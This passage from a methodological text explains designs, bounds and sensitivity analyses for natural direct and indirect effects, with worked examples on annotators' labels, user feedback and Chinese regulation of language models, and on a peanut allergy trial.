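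| Crossover | A in the first round only | Y(1, M(0)), and so the NIE | A set mediator acts like a natural one, and the first round does not affect the second |

In the parallel design, researchers estimate the total effect from the first group and the average of Y(a, m) for every combination of a and m from the second. Neither group shows how a unit's M(0) relates to its Y(1, m). Researchers don't need to know this if Robins and Greenland's no-interaction condition holds, because they can then measure the direct effect at any value of the mediator and subtract it from the total effect to get the indirect effect.

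An experiment can refute this condition but not confirm it. In the running example of annotators' labels, the condition is false, so the data give only a range for the NIE. Imai, in *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms*, notes that such a range can exclude zero. Here it includes zero, since the contested-question example produced the same data with an NIE of zero.

The Llama experiment is only part of a parallel design, because the researchers set the text but did not vary the treatment. To complete the design, they would need to repeat the training with and without the state's other influence on the developer.

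An encouragement design is useful when researchers cannot set the mediator directly. Brader and colleagues studied whether negative news stories about a Latino immigrant increase opposition to immigration by making readers anxious. An experimenter cannot assign anxiety, but can have people write about their own experiences in a way that raises it. *Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, 2011) outlines a design with six groups, in which researchers randomise the treatment, then encourage a higher value of the mediator, a lower one or neither.

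A developer could apply this design to annotators by showing them an example of a cautious label, a permissive label or no example before each question. The result would describe only the questions whose labels follow the example, not those on which annotators hold firm views, which may be the ones the group cares about most. If encouragement always worked, the design would become the parallel design and would again need the no-interaction condition to identify a single value.

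### What controlled direct effects can show

In *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) ask what a parallel design reveals without the no-interaction condition. In their main example, respondents evaluate nominees to the US Supreme Court. Some learn only a nominee's race, while others also learn the party. If race matters less to respondents who know the party, those who weren't told it were probably using race to guess it. Acharya and colleagues found that such guesses explained most of the effect of race.

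The *eliminated effect* is the total effect minus the controlled direct effect. It combines the indirect effect with an interaction, and the design cannot separate the two. This matters in the running example, where the total effect is 0.45.

| Labels fixed for every question | Controlled direct effect | Eliminated effect | Indirect part (NIE) | Interaction part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not cautious | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
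| Cautious | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.16 | −0.21 |

The eliminated effect changes sign depending on where the developer fixes the labels, while the NIE stays the same. In the contested-question example, the eliminated effects are again 0.25 and −0.05, but the NIE is zero. A large eliminated effect therefore shows that the group's influence depends on the labels, but not that it runs through them. Acharya and colleagues accept this because they count interactions as part of a mechanism.

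Controlled direct effects still answer some practical questions. A developer considering a ban on cautious labels learns that the group would still raise the rate of cautious answers by 20 percentage points. If a controlled direct effect is not zero, the group must also influence the model by some route other than the labels. Both conclusions require only that labels the developer imposes have the same effect as labels annotators choose, and they do not depend on cross-world independence.

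The manipulation may also be imperfect. Survey respondents may not believe what the researcher tells them about a nominee's party. Acharya and colleagues show that the experiment then measures the indirect and interaction effects of the information itself, not of the belief. Similarly, a model may not absorb the content of documents added to its training set, so the Llama experiment measures the effect of supplying the text.

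### The crossover design

In a crossover, each unit takes part twice. The researcher randomises the treatment in the first round and records the mediator and the outcome, then switches the treatment in the second round while holding the mediator at its recorded value. For units that began under A = 0, the second-round outcome is Y(1, M(0)), which researchers have to infer in other designs. For units that began under A = 1, the first-round outcomes give the average of Y(1, M(1)). The difference between the two averages is the NIE, and identifying it this way does not require cross-world independence.

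The main difficulty is carryover, since people remember the first round or change because of it. Imai says that the absence of carryover cannot be tested and suggests leaving more time between the rounds. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) discusses the same design for surveys in which respondents judge profiles with randomly chosen attributes. Interviewing people again weeks later would make the no-carryover assumption more plausible but cost more.

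Occasionally one round is enough. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) gives the example of a placebo trial. Everyone takes a tablet, so the psychological effect of being treated is the same for all, and any difference between the arms is the direct effect of the active ingredient. A noticeable side effect would spoil the comparison because some patients would realise they had received the drug. A developer could do something similar by having annotators label every question before they learn what the group wants. The developer could then randomise the group's other influence with the labels fixed at M(0), which would identify the natural direct effect.

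### Retraining as a crossover

According to Andrews and Didelez, Robins and Greenland meant a strict version of the crossover, in which everything returns to its state before the first exposure. This is rarely possible with people, but it is possible with a model's parameters. Developers save copies of them, called *checkpoints*, and loading one undoes all later training.

The definitions then suggest an experiment with three training runs, each from the same checkpoint:

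1. Train the model while the group is indifferent. Record the labels, M(0), and measure the rate of cautious answers, Y(0, M(0)).
2. Train it while the group wants caution, with the labels that annotators give in that case. This yields Y(1, M(1)).
3. Train it while the group wants caution, but use the labels from the first run. This yields Y(1, M(0)).

The NIE is the second result minus the third, and the NDE is the third minus the first. A fourth run combining an indifferent group with the labels from the second run would give the other version of the NIE. In the contested-question example, the second and third runs would give the same rate, so the estimated NIE would be zero, which is correct. A parallel design could not rule out an NIE of 0.16.

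The third run is informative only if the group has some other influence that the developer can switch on, such as lobbying that changes the company's rules for answers. Ali and colleagues did not need such a run when they compared models trained on different groups' ratings, because only the ratings differed.

The assumption that a set mediator acts like a natural one is also easier to defend here than with people. A training program processes a file of labels the same way whoever compiled it, provided that the developer copies the whole file, including any comments the program uses. But the assumption would fail if staff noticed that the imposed labels were unusually permissive and tightened the company's rules in response, because the original labels did not have that effect.

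In principle, retraining would even solve the recanting-witness problem. With user feedback as the mediator, the third run would combine the feedback from a world where the group is indifferent with the user base that the group's preference produces. The experiment would create this combination directly, so the analyst would not need to know how the user bases in the two worlds are related.

### What a checkpoint cannot restore

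Annotators will still remember what they have seen after the developer reloads a checkpoint, so if the same people label the questions in both of the first two runs, their first answers may affect their second. The developer could instead assign annotators at random to two panels, but then the panels would differ by chance as well as in what the group wanted. The developer would need several pairs of panels to average out the chance differences.

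Users are harder to reset, because a released model can change their habits and expectations. A legislature can repeal a law, but companies will remember it and may expect it to return. A crossover therefore requires a record of the mediator from before the group acted, or from people the group did not reach.

For Chinese state media, no such record exists, because nobody has a copy of the Chinese web as it would be with a free press. Deleting the 3.1 million matching documents would not produce one, since independent reporting would have replaced some of them. For a country whose government took control of the press recently, researchers could approximate M(0) with web text from before the takeover, although it would contain nothing about later events.

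Two training runs with the same treatment and labels can also behave differently because of their *random seeds*, which determine, among other things, the order in which a model sees its examples. Suppose the rate of cautious answers varies between such runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of 4.2 points, enough to hide an NIE of 4 points. With ten runs in each condition, the standard error of the difference would fall to 1.3 points. Testing one run at several checkpoints, as Waight and colleagues did with Llama, is not a substitute for repeating the training, because the checkpoints are successive states of the same run.

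Repeating runs is affordable for small models, but their results may not apply to the models people use. In the commercial models that Waight and colleagues audited, the gap between Chinese and English answers grew with model size, so an effect measured in a model with 13 billion parameters could be too low for a larger one. A company could run the crossover on a model it deploys by repeating only fine-tuning, the stage where annotators' labels usually enter. But any influence the group had on the pretraining text would already be in the checkpoint and would affect every run, so neither the direct nor the indirect effect would include it.

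## Bounds and sensitivity analysis when assumptions are dropped

A developer who can retrain a model on the labels of an indifferent world can measure Y(1, M(0)) directly. Analysts with only existing data can instead drop the assumptions they doubt and report every value of the effect that is still possible. Unlike a confidence interval, these *bounds* would stay just as wide with unlimited data. *Bounds for causal mediation effects*, by Breum, Didelez, Gabriel and Sachs, compares several sets of bounds using a trial on peanut allergy.

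### Bounds in the peanut trial

The trial randomly assigned 640 infants at high risk of peanut allergy, aged 4 to 11 months, to eat peanuts or avoid them. At 60 months, doctors gave the children peanut to test for allergy. Breum and colleagues analysed the 530 infants whose skin tests had been negative at the start. Of those who avoided peanuts, 13.7 per cent became allergic, compared with 1.9 per cent of those who ate them.

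The mediator is the ratio of two peanut-specific antibodies in the blood, IgG4 and IgE, measured at 60 months and recorded as above or below the sample average. Researchers believe this ratio reflects how the immune system adapts to peanuts. The natural direct effect (NDE) is the extra risk from avoiding peanuts if each child had the ratio that eating them would have produced.

| Assumptions | Direct effect of avoiding peanuts |
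|---|---|
| All | 0.066 |
| All except cross-world independence | −0.015 to 0.256 |
| Random assignment only | −0.322 to 0.413 |

In the first row, routes other than the antibody ratio account for 0.066 of the total difference of 0.118. The bounds in the second row rule out a direct effect above 0.256 but not one of zero, so the ratio could account for the whole benefit of eating peanuts. Most of this range is positive, but that is not evidence that the effect is positive, because bounds assign no probabilities to the values inside them. Breum and colleagues, however, take it as a sign that the ratio does not explain everything.

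The lower limit in the third row cannot be right, because the direct effect is a risk minus the 0.019 risk among children who ate peanuts, so it cannot fall below −0.019. The published formula has a minus sign where it should have a plus, which probably explains the error. The upper limit does not depend on that term. Assuming only random assignment, the trial still rules out a large protective direct effect of avoiding peanuts, but not a harmful one of up to 41 percentage points.

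Eating peanuts changes the antibody ratio at 30 months, which may affect both the later ratio and the allergy. When Breum and colleagues included the 30-month ratio as an additional mediator, they estimated a direct effect of 0.045. The range was 0 to 0.277 when they dropped cross-world independence, and −0.051 to 0.949 when they assumed only random assignment. This last range has a width of 1, so the risk in the mixed scenario could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

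### Valid and sharp bounds

Bounds are *valid* if they include every value of the effect that the data and assumptions allow. They are also *sharp* if the effect could equal either bound, which makes them the narrowest valid bounds. For a difference between two probabilities, an interval from −1 to 1 is always valid but rarely sharp.

For two mediators in sequence, Breum and colleagues found numerical examples in which bounds derived by assuming no unmeasured confounding extended beyond bounds that allowed for it. Stronger assumptions should never widen sharp bounds, so at least one set was not sharp. Both sets were still valid, so an analyst who accepts the stronger assumptions can use their overlap.

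Breum and colleagues also derived sharp bounds for separable effects. When there is one mediator and the only assumption is random assignment, these bounds are the same as those Sjölander derived for natural effects in 2009, so redefining the effect does not give tighter bounds from the same data. Breum and colleagues conclude that analysts who face unmeasured confounding should choose between natural and separable effects based on the question they want to answer.

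### Dropping only cross-world independence

In the running example of annotators' labels, the NIE is 0.68 minus the rate of cautious answers if the group wanted caution but the labels were those of an indifferent world. A question can get a cautious answer in that mixed world in two ways:

P(Y(1, M(0)) = 1) = P(M(0) = 0 and Y(1, 0) = 1) + P(M(0) = 1 and Y(1, 1) = 1)

The data give the probability of each event on its own, provided nothing confounds the treatment, the labels or the answers. They do not show how often the two events in each pair coincide. But if 80 per cent of questions have one property and 30 per cent have another, at least 10 per cent must have both and at most 30 per cent can. The general rule, due to Fréchet, is:

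max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q)

| Label under indifference | Share of questions (p) | Cautious answers with this label if the group wants caution (q) | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not cautious | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Cautious | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Sum | | | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The average of Y(1, M(0)) therefore lies between 0.2 and 0.7, and the NIE between 0.68 − 0.7 = −0.02 and 0.68 − 0.2 = 0.48. Robins and Richardson's published formula, which Andrews and Didelez reproduce, bounds the direct effect instead. It subtracts the indifferent rate of 0.23 from the same sums, which gives a range of −0.03 to 0.47. Subtracting this range from the total effect of 0.45 again puts the NIE between −0.02 and 0.48.

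Breum and colleagues point out that these bounds need not be sharp, because the sum of two sharp limits is not always sharp, but in this example they are. The NIE would be −0.02 if cautious labels always produced cautious answers on the 30 per cent of questions that would have them under indifference, and if all cautious answers given without such labels fell on the other 70 per cent. The average of Y(1, M(0)) would then be 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Under the opposite pattern, the average would be 0.2.

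The range is wide because labels vary a lot under indifference. Its width is at most twice the share of the rarer label. Suppose annotators in an indifferent world favoured caution on only 5 per cent of questions, with the rates under the group's wish unchanged. The average of Y(1, M(0)) would then lie between 0.35 and 0.45, and the NIE between 0.23 and 0.33, so an analyst could conclude, without assuming cross-world independence, that the labels matter. The mediation formula would give 0.26.

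### Keeping only randomisation

Even if unmeasured causes affect both labels and answers, randomly assigning A still shows how often each combination of label and answer occurs.

| | Cautious label, cautious answer | Cautious label, other answer | Other label, cautious answer | Other label, other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group wants caution | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Group is indifferent | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.56 |

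If a question's label would be the same whatever the group wanted, Y(1, M(0)) equals the answer the model gives when the group wants caution. But the label shares in the data are consistent with the group's wish changing every label, adding cautious labels to 70 per cent of questions and removing them from the other 30 per cent. The average of Y(1, M(0)) could then be anything from 0 to 1, so the NIE lies between −0.32 and 0.68.

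The published formula for the NIE gives the same result. Its lower limit is the largest of three expressions, here −0.32, −0.88 and −0.44, and its upper limit is the smallest of three others, here 0.68, 0.82 and 0.86.

Suppose the group's wish never removes a cautious label. Then 30 per cent of questions have one with or without the wish, 30 per cent never have one, and 40 per cent have one only because of the wish. Only this last group can contribute to the NIE, so the NIE cannot exceed 0.40. On 56 per cent of all questions, the label and the model's answer are both cautious. At most 30 of these percentage points can come from questions that would have cautious labels anyway, so at least 26 must come from those whose labels changed. If all the questions whose labels changed would have received cautious answers even with their old labels, the NIE could be as low as 0.26 − 0.40 = −0.14.

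| Assumptions kept | NIE |
|---|---|
| All | 0.16 |
| All except cross-world independence | −0.02 to 0.48 |
| The same, and the group never removes a cautious label | −0.02 to 0.40 |
| Random assignment only | −0.32 to 0.68 |
| Random assignment, and the group never removes a cautious label | −0.14 to 0.40 |

Nabi and Benkeser note that such a restriction, called *monotonicity*, can narrow bounds if an analyst has good reason to accept it. The main threat to it with annotators is a backlash. Some annotators might resent a campaign and favour permissive answers because of it, but they would not show up in the average if more annotators went along with the group.

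### When a treatment-induced confounder is on record

In 2014, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Phiri extended the Robins–Richardson bounds to cases with a treatment-induced confounder L, such as the user base, that the analyst has measured. Miles and colleagues later allowed the mediator to take more than two values. The method replaces the average outcome at each mediator value with one that adjusts for L:

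E[Y(1, m)] = Σₗ E[Y | A = 1, L = l, M = m] × P(L = l | A = 1)

The Fréchet limits then apply as before. In a constructed example, 60 per cent of releases are used mainly for personal advice when the group prefers agreeable answers. The table shows the share of releases that are agreeable under that preference.

| | Personal advice | Other uses | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback rewards agreeable answers | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
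| Feedback does not | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.44 |

If the group were indifferent, feedback would reward agreeable answers for 30 per cent of releases. The share of agreeable releases with that feedback would then lie between 0.14 + 0.08 = 0.22 and 0.44 + 0.30 = 0.74. In this example, feedback under the group's preference rewards agreeable answers for 90 per cent of personal-advice releases and 50 per cent of the others, which makes 68 per cent of releases agreeable. The NIE therefore lies between −0.06 and 0.46, whereas the interventional indirect effect is exactly 0.15. Both calculations use the same data on L, so the difference in precision comes entirely from the choice of effect.

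### Correlated errors

Bounds allow for a violation of any strength. A *sensitivity analysis* limits its strength with a parameter and shows how the estimate changes as the parameter does. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto's method uses two linear equations:

M = α₁ + βA + ε_M, Y = α₂ + δA + γM + ε_Y

The parameter ρ is the correlation between the errors ε_M and ε_Y. Sequential ignorability makes ρ zero. A positive ρ means that something outside the model pushes the mediator and the outcome in the same direction, so a regression overstates the effect of one on the other. The data do not determine ρ, but for each assumed value there is one estimate of the NIE:

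NIE(ρ) = β × (σ_Y/σ_M) × [r − ρ√((1 − r²)/(1 − ρ²))]

Here σ_M and σ_Y are the standard deviations of the residuals from regressing M and Y each on A alone, and r is the correlation between those residuals. The NIE is zero when ρ = r.

In the earlier linear model of user feedback, an analyst who ignored the user base got 0.63 instead of the correct 0.54. The model has an r of 0.59 and a true ρ of 0.11, and correcting the estimate with these values gives 0.54. An assumed ρ of 0.3 would reduce the estimate to 0.36. A ρ of 0.59 would reduce it to zero, but an omitted variable would then have to explain, for example, 59 per cent of the otherwise unexplained variation in both the feedback and the answers. The treatment affects the user base, so the correction works here only because the model is linear and has no interactions.

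A positive ρ could come from alarming questions in the annotator case, and from companies' business motives in the regulation case. But there is no regression to correct in the Chinese data, because the rules are the same for all public Chinese models.

The method also does not detect the problem in the contested-question example, where an analyst who correctly set the within-group correlation to zero would still get the NIE wrong.

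### The mediational E-value

The *mediational E-value* expresses how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to reduce an indirect effect to nothing. It comes from bounds on risk ratios that Ding and VanderWeele published in 2016. The NIE as a ratio in the running example is R = 0.68/0.52 = 1.31, and the E-value is:

R + √(R × (R − 1)) = 1.31 + √(1.31 × 0.31) ≈ 1.9

Two ratios measure the confounder's strength. The first is how many times more common cautious answers are at one level of the confounder than at another, among questions with the same label that the group wants answered cautiously. The second is the largest factor by which any level of the confounder is more common under indifference than in the other treatment group, among questions with the same label. If both ratios are below 1.9, the confounder cannot explain away the whole indirect effect. If the second is 1.5,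 the first must reach about 3.4 for the confounder to explain away the whole effect.

In the earlier annotation example, the developer's norm made cautious answers up to 2.7 times more common among questions with the same label. Among questions without cautious labels, the norm applied to 36 per cent under indifference and 17 per cent under the group's wish, a ratio of 2.1. An unrecorded norm of that strength could explain away an NIE ratio of 1.31. A threshold of 1.9 is therefore not reassuring when one team writes both the annotators' guide and the rules for answers.

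For users, the confounder could be a product change that encourages both favourable ratings and agreeable answers. If the group's preference led the developer to make that change, the confounder is treatment-induced and the E-value does not apply. For Chinese regulation, an analyst cannot calculate R because its denominator requires refusal rates from the empty cell.

### Sensitivity to cross-world confounding

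Andrews and Didelez wrote in 2020 that, to their knowledge, nobody had developed a sensitivity analysis for cross-world confounders such as the gene in their knee surgery example. At least one now exists, and an older method already covered more than it seemed to.

The E-value's second ratio compares the two treatment groups, so it can detect the trait in the contested-question example. Among questions with cautious labels, 30 per cent are contested when the group wants caution and all are contested when the group is indifferent, a ratio of 3.3. The ratio for answers reaches about 8. Both are well above 1.9, which correctly indicates that the trait could remove the whole effect. But people often describe the E-value as the confounder's association with the mediator and the outcome, and this trait never has both associations within one treatment group.

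*Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation* (2026) addresses the problem more directly. It introduces the *bridge score*, which summarises a unit's covariates by how likely they make a given mediator value under each treatment. Its sensitivity function compares the average of Y(1, m) among units whose mediator is m with the average among similar units in the same treatment group. Under indifference, this comparison concerns Y(1, m) and M(0), which belong to different worlds.

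In the contested-question example, the difference is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for cautious labels and 0.54 − 0.4 = 0.14 for the others. The average of these differences, weighted by the labels' shares under indifference (0.3 and 0.7), is 0.16. Adding this to the mediation formula's 0.52 gives the correct 0.68.

The analyst doesn't know these differences but can limit each one:

|difference| ≤ √(v × (g − 1))

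Here v is the variance of the average outcome across levels of the hidden trait, and g is the largest factor by which learning the mediator value raises the probability of any one of those levels. For cautious labels in the example, v is 0.017 and g is 1/0.3 = 3.33, so the limit is 0.20, which the contested questions reach.

*Causal sensitivity analyses for indirect and spillover mediation effects in cluster-randomized trials* (Ohnishi, Daniels and Li, 2026) applies this method to a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic pain. The trial assigned 106 primary care providers to offer the therapy or usual care, and the analysis included 850 of their patients. The mediator was pain impact after six months, and the outcome was disability after twelve. Average disability was 0.61 with the therapy and 0.68 without, on a scale from 0 to 1. The benefit did not depend on how the researchers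 handled mediation, but how it was divided between direct and indirect effects changed under plausible amounts of confounding.

They also split the indirect effect into a part through a patient's own pain and a part through the pain of the provider's other patients. The same split would make sense for a language model, where the label on one question can change the answers to others. The split requires a further cross-world assumption, because it combines a patient's pain under the therapy with other patients' pain under usual care. Ohnishi and colleagues replaced that assumption with a *Gaussian copula*, which uses correlations chosen by the analyst to join distributions that the data identify. Varying the correlations hardly changed the split, and the patient's own pain accounted for most of the indirect effect. Relaxing both assumptions together made the results much less certain.

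This copula links one patient's mediator to other patients' mediators, so it does not address the trait that concerned Andrews and Didelez. Neither does the copula in an earlier paper, *Identification and estimation of causal mechanisms in cluster-randomized trials with post-treatment confounding* (Ohnishi, Daniels and colleagues, 2025), which studied cash payments to families in Nicaragua, with diet as the mediator and children's height for their age as the outcome. The payments also required health check-ups, which could affect both diet and height. The copula's parameter is the correlation between a child's check-ups with and without the payments. The earlier feedback example, in which the NIE was 1.19 − 0.2ρ, was the same kind of analysis. The Nicaraguan study still assumes that, given the check-ups, diet under either condition is independent of Y(a, m).

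That copula's parameter links only the two values of the confounder, so it does not cover cross-world confounding. *Semiparametric causal mediation analysis in cluster-randomized trials with post-treatment confounding* (Ham, Cheng and Li, 2026) describes the copula as linking the mediator to the outcome, which would make it cover such confounding. For the pain trial, the paper itself estimates interventional effects, which need no such parameter.

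*Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026) addresses dependence between mediators and outcomes across worlds. Its sensitivity functions measure the gap between two average outcomes that would be equal under cross-world independence. The paper adapts a method that Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser proposed in 2012 for a single treatment and mediator, so the basic idea predates Andrews and Didelez's remark.

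All of these tools assume that the analyst has defined the treatment, mediator and outcome correctly. They don't correct the problem when an average rating hides the differences that cause a model's behaviour. Only the cluster methods allow for interference, and only within clusters. The bounds labelled "random assignment only" also assume that assignment was random, which can't be assumed for a government's preferences or annotators' politics.

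### Whether wide bounds are useful

Analysts often dismiss bounds that include zero as uninformative. In one of Andrews and Didelez's simulated worst cases, the true direct effect was −0.055 and the bounds ran from −0.424 to 0.566, which is too wide to guide a decision about knee surgery. Some researchers therefore prefer sensitivity analysis, because it can use prior knowledge about how badly an assumption is likely to fail. Andrews and Didelez still recommend reporting the bounds when possible. If the bounds are wide, any narrower result depends heavily on added assumptions, which the analyst has to defend.

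The objection is fair when someone has to act. A developer deciding whether to replace its annotators learns little from a range of −0.02 to 0.48. If the developer has good evidence that no hidden trait affects both labels and policy reviews, a sensitivity analysis around 0.16 is more useful. But that evidence has to come from the developer's procedures, because it can't be obtained from the label and answer rates. Reporting only the 0.16 would hide that the same rates are compatible with no indirect effect.

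Breum and colleagues suggest reporting three results for natural effects: the point estimate, the bounds without cross-world independence, and the bounds that also allow for unmeasured confounding. Readers can then see how much each assumption contributes. Bounds estimated from a sample also need confidence intervals, and Breum and colleagues warn that the usual resampling methods may perform poorly in small samples. With only a few training runs or model releases, sampling error could be as serious as the missing assumptions.

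Because the cell for Chinese models without the rules is empty, their refusal rate there could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Their rate under the rules is 0.35, so the NIE lies between −0.65 and 0.35. If we assume that neither the rules nor the party's other influence ever makes refusals less common, and that the American models' rate of 0.01 represents an indifferent party, the range narrows to between 0 and 0.34. The NIE could therefore still account for none or all of the gap between Chinese and American models.
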